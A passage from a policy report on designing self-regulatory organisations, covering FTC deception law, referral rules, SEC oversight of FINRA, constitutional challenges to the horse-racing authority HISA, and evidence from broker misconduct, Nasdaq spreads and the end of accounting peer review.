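Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A firm therefore may not tell customers that it follows a voluntary code when it does not, even if no law requires it to follow the code or make the claim.

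The FTC used this reasoning against Google in 2012. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their devices by default, and then placed them. Google also belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data, and the FTC alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with that code. Google paid $22.5 million to settle without admitting liability.

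The FTC could seek that fine only because Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order to stop and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. One exception applies to companies that have received formal notice that the FTC has already found a practice unlawful. An FTC template letter about endorsements warned recipients of penalties of up to $43,792 per violation, an amount that rises with inflation. This exception is of little use against a new kind of broken promise, because the FTC will not yet have found the practice unlawful.

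Compensation has also become harder to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its main route to the federal courts to recover money for consumers. The agency can still seek refunds in other ways, but these are often slower and have stricter conditions.

The wording of a company's claim also affects how easily an authority can challenge it. A statement that a company "takes safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. A target for the future is harder to challenge than a claim about present conduct, but authorities can still try. New York's attorney general sued the beef producer JBS under state law over its goal of reaching net zero emissions. Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2025) quotes the allegation that JBS had "no viable plan" to get there. The case suggests that a promise can be deceptive as soon as a company makes it, if the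 company has no basis for it.

The largest gap is that the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for failing to make them. A company can protect itself by promising less, or by announcing that it will no longer follow the code. An SRO can narrow this gap by requiring companies to publish a specific commitment as a condition of membership, for example that they will follow a named code and admit inspectors twice a year. If a member breaks its commitment, the SRO can send the agency the dated statement, the inspection record and evidence that customers relied on the promise.

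### How referrals fail

When an agency ignores referrals, it weakens the SRO more than the number of cases suggests, because other members notice. A designer can ask the agency to commit to replying within a fixed period and giving reasons if it declines a case. The FTC's published closing letters come close to this, but advertisers can wrongly present them as vindication. When it closed a case over "Built in USA" claims, the FTC (2019) warned that its decision did not mean there had been no violation. Citeline's headline *Salonpas Ad Claims Pass FTC Test After Firm Refuses NAD Review* leaves out this distinction.

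An SRO can also use a referral to avoid deciding a case itself. Punishing a powerful member is unpleasant, and sending the file to an agency looks decisive even if the agency never opens it. Regularly punishing small members but referring large ones would suggest that an SRO was doing this. One remedy is to require the SRO to finish its own case after a referral. Prosecutors sometimes ask a regulator to wait to avoid alerting a suspect, so the rule could allow a pause, but only at the agency's written request and until a stated date.

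A self-regulator can also refer too few cases. Laura Brett, then NAD's director, said she viewed referrals as a failure of the self-regulatory process, according to LexBlog. That view encourages staff to keep negotiating, which is sensible for a mattress advertisement but dangerous when a delay could injure people.

Confidentiality creates a more difficult trade-off, because it encourages members to speak freely but can leave the public unaware of a problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its plant ratings from the public to encourage that openness. Parties to NAD cases agree to keep the proceedings confidential, not to subpoena NAD's files for later lawsuits and not to use its decisions in advertising. In October 2025 NAD publicly accused AT&T of breaking the last of these promises by issuing a press release and a video (BBB National Programs, 2025). NAD does publish its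 final decisions, so customers eventually learn what it found. FINRA, however, normally keeps individual referrals secret, so an investor may keep sending money to a suspected fraudster while the SEC considers the case.

Secrecy is easier to justify during an investigation than after it. An SRO could publish each referral and its outcome, leaving out the member's trade secrets, once the agency has finished with the case or after a fixed delay.

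### When cooperation turns an SRO into an arm of the state

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but it restrains only the government. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use statements against police officers who had made them under threat of losing their jobs. A broker who refuses to answer FINRA also risks losing his career. But as long as FINRA counts as private, it can bar him for refusing or, if he answers, pass his answers to a prosecutor who could not have forced him to give them.

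A federal appeals court accepted this arrangement in *United States v. Solomon* (1975). A brokerage executive had testified to the New York Stock Exchange, whose rules penalised refusal to testify, and was later prosecuted. The court held that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination did not apply because the Exchange had questioned him for its own purposes.

The answer can change if the government is behind the questions. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) added a test based on who runs the body. The Supreme Court treated the association, a private regulator of school sports, as part of the state because public school officials were closely entwined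 in its management. An SRO with many public officials on its board could be treated the same way.

Sharing evidence with prosecutors does not by itself mean that a self-regulator is acting for the state. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), brokerage staff under criminal investigation tried to block demands for their testimony from the regulator that later became part of FINRA. They lost because the demands came from the regulator's own inquiry and prosecutors had not directed them. A regulator that investigates jointly with government runs a greater risk of being treated as acting for the state. The same regulator barred the investment banker Frank Quattrone for refusing to testify while he faced a criminal inquiry. The SEC set the bar aside in 2006 because the regulator had been investigating jointly with government agencies and had not given him a proper chance to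 argue that it was acting for the state.

Two later cases show that the problem extends beyond finance regulators. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the government had in effect outsourced an interest rate investigation to Deutsche Bank, whose lawyers questioned a trader who faced dismissal if he refused to answer. She treated his answers as compelled by the government but found that prosecutors had not used them improperly. *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned a private non-profit clearinghouse that receives reports of child abuse images from internet companies and forwards them to the police. An appeals court held that the clearinghouse was a governmental body or agent, partly because Congress had given it special duties and powers, and that it had therefore conducted a search under the Constitution when it opened a suspect's email.

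An SRO can lower the risk by recording its own reason for every demand, keeping its investigators separate from staff who assist prosecutors, and refusing to ask questions on an agency's behalf. The agency can ask for finished evidence in writing. These precautions take time, since witnesses may have to tell their story twice, but they protect both the SRO's power to demand answers and the prosecutor's case.

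### Choosing a referral rule

A designer can combine three kinds of referral rule. A mandatory rule requires staff to refer a case once they judge that the evidence meets a stated threshold. A discretionary rule lets them weigh whether a referral would help. An automatic rule triggers a referral after an event that takes no judgement to identify, such as a missed deadline.

| Referral rule | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Where it fits best |
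|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Staff cannot protect a powerful member or negotiate while danger continues | Members may disclose less; cautious staff may flood the agency; a duty written into law strengthens the argument that the SRO acts for the state | Suspected crimes and serious danger to outsiders |
| Discretionary | Staff can send the agency its most promising cases and settle minor ones privately | Favouritism is hard to detect, and an SRO can use a referral, or the lack of one, to avoid a difficult decision | Suspected misconduct by non-members, and violations for which the SRO's own penalty may be enough |
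| Automatic | Members know the consequence in advance, and nobody at the SRO has to accuse a colleague | It treats a clerical lapse like defiance unless the rule allows a short period to put things right, and it loses force if the agency does nothing | Refusal to take part, to admit inspectors or to carry out a final ruling |

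## Government supervision, appeals and constitutional limits

An SRO chooses which cases to refer, so an agency that waited for referrals would never see cases the SRO mishandled or ignored. The agency therefore needs powers it can use without the SRO's cooperation. In the United States, those powers also help determine whether a private regulator is constitutional.

### What section 19 lets the SEC do

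Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act governs the SEC's supervision of FINRA and the other securities SROs. An SRO must file a proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the Act. The SEC has 45 days from publication to act, but it can extend the process to 240 days. If it misses the final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. A few kinds of change, such as new membership fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

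Section 19 also lets the SEC delete, add to or replace an SRO's rules on its own initiative. The power to approve rules is of little use when an SRO prefers not to propose any, as might happen if its members are happy with a weak rule on disclosing markups. Congress left out the power to change rules when it copied the securities model for horse racing, and an appeals court struck the law down as a result.

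The SEC can also review sanctions. A firm or person whom FINRA has punished has 30 days to apply for review, and the SEC can take up a case without an application. It uses the record to decide for itself whether the firm or person did what FINRA found and whether that broke a rule. It can cancel or reduce a sanction that it considers excessive or oppressive, but it cannot increase one. A cheated customer has no right to appeal against a light penalty. To seek a heavier penalty, the SEC has to bring its own case under federal securities law.

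Section 19 also requires an SRO to enforce its rules. If it fails without reasonable justification, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a ruling on horse racing, Judge Duncan (2026) lists further SEC powers, including taking over the enforcement of FINRA's rules and removing FINRA's directors for cause.

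Deregistration, the heaviest of these sanctions, is hard to use against FINRA because the SEC would then have to police more than 3,000 brokerages itself or find another body to do it. The enforcement pyramid applies to an SRO as much as to its members. FINRA's directors know how hard deregistration would be, so they have more reason to fear a smaller step, such as the removal of a director or the loss of one function.

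### Two appeals to the SEC

FINRA accused Scottsdale Capital Advisors, an Arizona brokerage, of selling unregistered shares in violation of section 5 of the Securities Act. A FINRA panel fined the firm $1.5 million and barred its founder. After FINRA's appeal council ruled in 2018, the firm, its founder and two officers appealed to the SEC.

In September 2021 the SEC vacated FINRA's findings of violations as well as its sanctions. Vacating the findings matters to a broker because a finding that stands increases the sanction in any later case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US regulatory team delivers win for Scottsdale Capital Advisors before the SEC* (2021) calls the victory "rare", though the firm represented the winners and had an interest in saying so.

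The respondents waited about three years for this result. The SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-18612* lists at least 12 orders in which the agency gave itself more time to decide. A bar remains in force during the wait unless the SEC grants a stay, so a broker can be out of the industry for years before the SEC finds that FINRA was wrong.

The SEC can also send a case back. In December 2023 it upheld FINRA's findings that Southeast Investments, a North Carolina brokerage, had supervised its staff poorly and failed to preserve emails. It returned other claims to FINRA and said FINRA might need to let the respondents cross-examine four witnesses. FINRA's council had decided the case in May 2019, and the SEC was still dealing with it in January 2026 (SEC, 2026). Sending a case back can make the hearing fairer, but the respondent has to repeat part of the process.

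### Why tighter supervision costs speed

The SEC supervised the securities SROs much less closely before 1975. When the New York Stock Exchange cut off Harold Silver's telephone lines in 1959, the SEC could not review the decision. The 1975 amendments gave it the power to review a much wider range of rules and sanctions. In 1987 the Supreme Court described the SEC's authority over SRO rules as broad enough to require any rule it considered necessary.

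The SEC also influences SROs informally. An SRO that needs approval for its next rule has good reason to listen when SEC staff suggest changing it. The Cato Institute essay calls the whole development the "federalization" of self-regulation, in which the private body keeps the daily work while the agency increasingly determines the rules and reviews the results. The essay acknowledges that some of this was justified because self-regulation had failed in the past.

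Under loose government supervision, a private body can ruin a firm without answering to anyone voters can remove, but tight supervision brings the delays that were a reason for not using an agency. An SRO gains little by drafting a rule in a month if approval then takes eight months.

Deadlines help only if the agency has enough staff to meet them. An overworked agency may let through a rule that nobody has read carefully if silence counts as approval, or paralyse the SRO if silence counts as rejection. It may be better to let technical changes take effect at once, subject to later reversal, and to require prior approval where a mistake would be hard to undo. The Cato Institute essay also suggests that the statute should set deadlines for appeals and specify what a firm may do while its appeal is pending.

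### From coal prices to telephone charges

Under the private non-delegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only when it is subordinate to a public one. The doctrine grew out of New Deal laws that let industries regulate themselves. The Supreme Court struck down the first of these laws in 1935, and with it the legal basis for the investment bankers' code.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let part of the coal industry bind the rest. If the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, their agreement applied to every mine. Similar agreements could set minimum wages for a district. Larger producers could therefore raise a small competitor's labour costs. The Court objected that Congress had given private people power over a minority whose interests might be opposed to their own.

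Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers supplied expertise and proposed minimum prices to a public commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

For decades, appeals courts relied on this distinction to uphold the securities SROs. But the important claim now is that Congress improperly delegated the power to enforce the law. Duncan points out that the main cases concerned the power to make rules, and none addressed this claim.

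The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service in poorly served areas, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set their payments. The Court upheld this arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can review its work afresh and decides whether the projections take effect. The company makes no policy. An SRO that investigates and fines people presents a harder case.

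### Alpine and the timing of an expulsion

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned whether SEC review comes too late if an expulsion has already taken effect. Alpine, a Utah brokerage under common ownership with Scottsdale, was already appealing one expulsion within FINRA when FINRA accused it of violating a cease-and-desist order. FINRA started an expedited proceeding that could have expelled Alpine immediately. Alpine could then have appealed to the SEC, but the expulsion would have stayed in force unless the SEC suspended it.

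The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concluded that this was probably unconstitutional. A brokerage that has to close loses customers and staff it cannot easily get back if it wins two years later, so in practice FINRA would have made the final decision. The court therefore prohibited FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review had run out.

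The court let the hearing itself go ahead, although one of the three judges would have stopped it. It was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, so it judged which arguments were likely to succeed and did not finally decide them. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

The ruling leaves FINRA most of its powers, since a firm can usually pay a fine and recover the money later. Bars are a harder case because a broker's career, like Alpine's business, may not survive the wait for the SEC's decision. The ruling did not settle whether a bar can take effect before the SEC reviews it, and barred brokers are very likely to raise the question.

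### The horse-racing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave the racing authority HISA, a private corporation, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. The original Act required the FTC to approve any HISA rule consistent with it. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's policy.

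The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down for this reason in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change HISA's rules, using wording borrowed from section 19. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have accepted it.

They disagree about enforcement. HISA can demand records, search stables, fine trainers and sue them. Another private body handles most of the work in doping cases. An administrative law judge and the FTC can each review a sanction afresh, but penalties generally remain in force during the review. In one case, HISA's investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left in his trailer. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The judge upheld the penalty even though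 the veterinarian had bought the substance before it was banned and had not tried to use it, and the FTC declined to review the case.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio among other states, considers HISA subordinate to the FTC because the FTC could use its new rule-making power to control enforcement. For instance, the FTC could restrict HISA's subpoenas or require it to get permission before suing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), the court wrote in a unanimous opinion that HISA "lacks the final say" over both rule-making and enforcement.

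The Fifth Circuit thinks the FTC could not lawfully do this. Duncan reads the statute as giving HISA the decisions to investigate and to sue, which an agency cannot reassign by rule. He also considers FTC review at the end of a case insufficient. He imagines a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, while the police can only review the fines. Everyone, he argues, would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. If a driver settled, the police might never see the case.

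The courts are partly answering different questions. The Sixth Circuit asks whether the FTC could take control, while the Fifth Circuit asks who is in control now. The Sixth Circuit's question is a natural one because the plaintiffs have challenged the law as a whole, so they must show that it could not be valid in any circumstances. But the FTC's power to take control does little to help a trainer if the FTC never writes the rules that would protect him.

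Duncan distinguishes FINRA from HISA because the SEC can investigate brokers, issue subpoenas and enforce the rules itself, and because FINRA cannot bring the lawsuits that HISA can. He expressly takes no position on whether FINRA is constitutional. To satisfy both courts, a legislature could write the missing powers into the statute, letting the agency stop an investigation, take over a case or refuse permission to sue.

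### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three appeals court rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. Both courts that have ruled again reached the same result as before.

| Appeals court | Before the Supreme Court's order | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Enforcement unconstitutional (2024) | Same result, 11 June 2026 |
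| Sixth Circuit | Law upheld (2023) | Same result, 17 December 2025 |
| Eighth Circuit | Law upheld by a divided panel (2024) | No new ruling by July 2026 |

On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Court gave HISA and the federal government until 28 August to respond. After the Fifth Circuit's June ruling, HISA's chief executive signalled that HISA would ask the Court to review that case too, according to FBT Gibbons. Until the Court resolves the disagreement, an SRO's enforcement powers may be valid in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit, but invalid in Texas, which is in the Fifth.

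HISA has kept operating in most of the country because the Fifth Circuit suspended its own decision. But separate litigation has stopped enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia, FBT Gibbons reports. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* adds that Texas, which has stayed outside the scheme, cannot send broadcasts of its races to other states for betting.

Government involvement has also opened HISA's fees to legal challenge. Churchill Downs sued after receiving a bill of about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky held that ordinary administrative law applied to HISA's fee formula, which depended on the prize money at each track, and found the formula arbitrary. HISA now charges according to the number of horses that start.

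### Officials, juries and the President

An SRO can avoid the delegation problem by moving closer to government, but it then becomes subject to rules that apply to government. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors. The statute called it a private corporation, but the SEC appointed its members, and the parties agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could dismiss those members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. It held that these two layers of protection from dismissal left the President with too little control. The Court left the board in place, but the SEC can now dismiss its members at will.

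A legislature that wants the government to choose an SRO's directors must consider how the government can remove them. In *Consumers' Research*, government appointment of the board helped to show that the private company was subordinate. But under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation that Congress creates for public purposes counts as part of the government if the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its board. Its directors may then need to be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers.

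The Fifth Circuit used *Lebron* to hold that HISA's directors are not federal officers, since the government neither created the corporation nor appoints them. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the court should have asked how much federal power the directors exercise. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes a similar argument against FINRA, and his organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made it in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If courts accepted this argument, Congress would have to change how FINRA chooses the people who run it, because giving the SEC more powers of review would not fix the defect.

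In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a hedge fund manager and his firm had a right to a jury trial when the SEC used its own administrative court to fine them $300,000 for fraud. FINRA has no juries, but the right restrains government, so an SRO can argue that its own fines are private discipline. That argument weakens as the SRO's powers come to resemble an agency's. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports that a Florida horse trainer asked a federal court in October 2026 to cancel his doping sanctions, partly because he had no jury trial.

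The limits of *Jarkesy* are still unclear. Law360's *Up Next At High Court* lists a case about whether the Department of Labor can impose civil penalties through its in-house courts, scheduled for the Supreme Court's November 2026 sitting. A broad ruling for the department would probably also help SROs that impose fines for breaches of specialised rules.

*Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President remove commissioners of the FTC, which supervises HISA. This gives HISA a clearer line of accountability to an elected official, which may help its defenders. But a President who dislikes an SRO's decision can also put pressure on the agency that reviews it. If the same reasoning applies to the SEC, a designer can no longer count on an independent commission to protect an SRO from politics. Published reasons and appeals to a court would have to provide more of that protection.

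### Datafin and review by the courts

British courts used a different method to control a private regulator. In 1986 the UK Takeover Panel still had no statutory power. Datafin, part of a group bidding for the printing company McCorquodale, complained to the Panel that an investor was working with a rival bidder in breach of the takeover code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin went to court. The Panel argued that the courts could not review a body whose power did not come from the state.

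In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that courts could review the Panel's decisions. It considered what the Panel did as well as the source of its power. The Panel was performing a public function, the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating, and public authorities backed its sanctions. The court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision and left it in place.

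The judges were worried that companies would use lawsuits to delay hostile bids. Lord Donaldson said that courts should normally let the Panel's decisions take effect and correct errors of law afterwards for the benefit of later cases. This allowed the Panel to keep acting quickly, but a bidder that lost a company because of a mistake could not expect the court to undo the takeover. In *Alpine*, where the sanction would have destroyed the firm, the court put protection from such mistakes ahead of speed.

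*Datafin* does not cover every private regulator. In 1993, the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's decision to disqualify one of the Aga Khan's horses over a banned substance. The club then governed British racing, but its authority over him came from a contract, so he could sue for breach of contract instead. Under English law, an SRO is more likely to face judicial review if the government has built it into a system of public regulation.

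### What can stay private

The Cato Institute essay proposes dividing functions by how coercive they are, so that private bodies are free to test and advise but cannot shut a firm out of the market on their own. The table applies that principle to an American SRO with delegated power. Where the courts disagree, the table follows the stricter ruling, so the design is more cautious than some courts require. An SRO that relies only on contract can do more without an agency's approval, but it has less protection from antitrust law.

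| Function | Can the SRO act alone? | What the supervising agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Research, advice and voluntary standards | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Routine inspections that members have agreed to | Yes, under published procedures | Inspect a sample of members itself |
| Warnings and agreed repairs | Yes | Read a sample of the files |
| Settlements | Only for minor violations | Have the power to veto the others |
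| Binding rules | No | Approve them first and keep the power to rewrite them |
| Subpoenas and searches backed by law | No | Approve them in advance |
| Fines and short suspensions | Only if the member does not appeal | Review the case afresh before the sanction takes effect |
| Emergency restrictions | For a few days | Confirm or lift them by a fixed deadline |
| Bars and expulsion where membership is compulsory | No | Review the merits before the person or firm has to stop work |
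| Lawsuits to enforce the law | No | Decide whether to sue, and control the case |

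## What the record in finance shows

Finance offers the best evidence on whether self-regulation protects the public. SROs have operated there for decades, and FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in BrokerCheck, an online database that researchers can analyse.

### How to judge an SRO

| Measure | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | Customers' losses from misconduct, relative to the money they entrust to members | Many victims never learn that misconduct caused their losses |
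| Repeat offending | The share of people with a record who offend again | Offenders may move to a field that the SRO cannot see |
| Detection of large frauds | Who discovered each fraud, and how long it had been running | Large frauds are rare, so a few quiet years prove little |
| Independence of decisions | Whether the SRO punishes powerful members as readily as weak ones | Written procedures may differ from what committees actually do |

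Fines are easier to count than any of these, but a higher total can mean either more violations or better detection.

The number of complaints also depends on when investors notice misconduct. Using BrokerCheck, Honda (2025) found that misconduct generally went undetected for a long time, but that investors reacted much faster when markets were falling, apparently because heavy losses led them to blame their advisers. Complaints and penalties can therefore jump after a crash even if brokers behave no worse. An SRO may also look successful during a long boom because customers have not yet checked their accounts.

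### How often brokers offend again

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. BrokerCheck sorts the entries on a broker's record into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, do not indicate wrongdoing. The study counted six categories as misconduct, including regulatory penalties, criminal offences and complaints that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer. Firms sometimes settle weak complaints to save legal costs, but the median settlement was $40,000, which is a large amount to pay to end a weak complaint.

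By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record. About half of the misconduct entries came from customer disputes and about one in six from a regulator's action, so FINRA's inspections probably uncovered a minority of the cases.

Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had more than one entry. Bad luck cannot explain this. In any one year, 0.6% of all advisers received a new misconduct entry, and the study observed offenders for an average of 3.6 years after their first. If misconduct were random, the share of repeat offenders would be

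1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2%.

Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, even when compared with others at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. The chance of another entry on an adviser's record was 11% in the first year after an offence and still 1.5% in the ninth. Part of the 11% may be double counting, because a single episode can produce several entries over more than a year, but that hardly explains the 1.5%.

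Employers were stricter than these numbers suggest. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less and employed more advisers with misconduct records. More than one in seven advisers at the brokerage Oppenheimer had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

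Anyone can look up a broker on BrokerCheck, so customers could avoid repeat offenders, but many probably don't know the records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with more elderly and fewer well-educated residents. An SRO that relies on disclosure therefore gives the least protection to the customers most exposed to misconduct.

### Brokers who leave for insurance

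FINRA has tried to stop firms from hiring so many offenders. In 2018 it proposed that firms get its approval before hiring brokers with a substantial history of misconduct. In 2019 it proposed restrictions on firms that employed unusually many of them, including a requirement that some of these firms set money aside for customers' claims. It adopted both rules in 2021, largely as proposed.

Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, tested the proposals' effects using combined records on brokers, investment advisers and people licensed to sell insurance. They compared targeted brokers with similar colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, who might have blemished records but fell outside FINRA's definition. The targeted brokers became significantly more likely to give up their FINRA registration after 2018, and thousands left.

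But 98% of those who left FINRA were still licensed to sell insurance at the time of the study. Almost all of the effect came from brokers who already held an insurance licence, so leaving FINRA did not end their careers. Among brokers in general, those with an insurance licence were almost 36 percentage points more likely than usual to leave FINRA in the year after serious misconduct, compared with at most 3.3 points for those with no other licence.

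Moving into insurance mostly did not take bad brokers away from people's savings. Among former brokers working in insurance, 92% could sell annuities, retirement products that sometimes carry high commissions, while fewer than 15% could sell products such as home insurance. Those with a history of misconduct continued to offend at higher rates, and brokers were more likely to make the move in states with lenient insurance regulators.

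A bar may achieve little on its own, as one broker's career shows. FINRA barred him in 2008 over allegations that he had lost clients' money and sent them false account statements. In 2010 the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and barred him from the markets it regulates. In July 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida.

Because the study had a comparison group, it is good evidence that FINRA's rules pushed people out, but it did not measure whether investors as a whole lost less money. Honigsberg and colleagues suspect that the rules mainly put the targeted brokers under weaker supervision. A legislature could extend statutory disqualification beyond securities by requiring regulators in neighbouring fields to review the licence of anyone an SRO has barred.

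### What the SEC's inspections reveal

Congress requires its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report every three years on how the SEC oversees FINRA. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) found that the SEC had no documented procedure for deciding which of FINRA's deficiencies to track. The SEC then began grading each of its findings about FINRA by significance and set itself performance goals.

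The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to the latest review, GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). The inspections covered eight of the ten subjects Congress had listed, such as conflicts of interest and executive pay, and the SEC dealt with the other two separately. The SEC met its goal for the share of findings that FINRA agreed to correct. It could not judge whether FINRA corrected serious problems on time, because it made no findings serious enough to count in fiscal year 2023.

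That may mean FINRA was doing well, or that the SEC did not look hard enough. Outsiders cannot tell, because the SEC classed the findings as sensitive and GAO left them out of the public version. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* points out that GAO's reviews may be the only regular independent check on the SEC's supervision of FINRA. The public knows how often the SEC inspects FINRA and what subjects it covers, but not how well FINRA does its job.

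### Nasdaq's missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers there earned the spread, the difference between the prices at which they bought and sold a share. They quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in theory push the spread down to 12.5 cents. If every dealer avoided odd eighths and quoted only in quarters, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would then pay at least $125 more than with a 12.5-cent spread.

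In a 1994 paper, William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991 with 100 similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes on the exchanges used the full range of eighths of a dollar, but quotes for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths. They could find no innocent explanation that fitted the data, and they raised the possibility of tacit collusion. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Within days, dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks began to use odd eighths, and the spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half.

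The SEC investigated the NASD and published a highly critical report in August 1996. Dealers had made hostile calls to other dealers who narrowed their spreads. The NASD had seen signs of the practice but had not properly investigated it. Meanwhile, it had vigorously pursued small firms whose customers used an automated order system to profit from the dealers' slow price changes. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. The NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave outsiders more influence on its boards.

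This resembles the outcome in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, where weak enforcement raises members' income at customers' expense. The NASD's disciplinary statistics would not have revealed the problem, because the NASD punished many people, but not the dealers with the most influence over it. Two academics found it because price data were available and they could compare them with another market. An SRO that publishes detailed data about its members' conduct gives outsiders a chance to catch what its staff overlook or prefer to ignore.

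### Enron and the end of peer review

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves. Every three years, a firm had another firm review the quality of its auditing. The profession funded the board that oversaw this system. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of auditors' independence from their clients, the profession's representatives refused to fund them.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Within weeks of the collapse, Andersen released a favourable review of its quality controls by Deloitte, one of the four other giant accounting firms. When so few firms review each other, a firm that reviews another harshly has to expect the same in return.

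Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and punish auditors and set their standards. The PCAOB is not an SRO, because the profession neither runs it nor pays for most of it. The SEC approves its budget, and a fee on public companies and brokers supplies $306.0 million of the $362.1 million for 2026 (SEC, 2026).

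The board still exists in December 2026, but its budget for the year is 9.4% smaller than the one before, and it has taken a lighter approach. In January the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three new members. Law360's *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* reports that both the board and the SEC brought fewer cases against auditors in 2025. Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the board proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

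The SEC has also set up its own group for auditor cases, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it may take over as the main enforcer. An SEC official has complained that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, which gives accounting firms a reason to drag them out. But the board does not seem ready to give up enforcement. On 10 November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

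The accounting profession lost control of enforcement when self-regulation ended. Enforcement could still become less strict, because it now depends largely on the SEC, whose leadership changes with elections.

### Britain replaces its SROs

The Financial Services Act 1986 let British financial firms regulate themselves under a supervisor, the Securities and Investments Board. By the mid-1990s there were three main SROs, one each for securities dealers, fund managers and firms that sold investments to the public.

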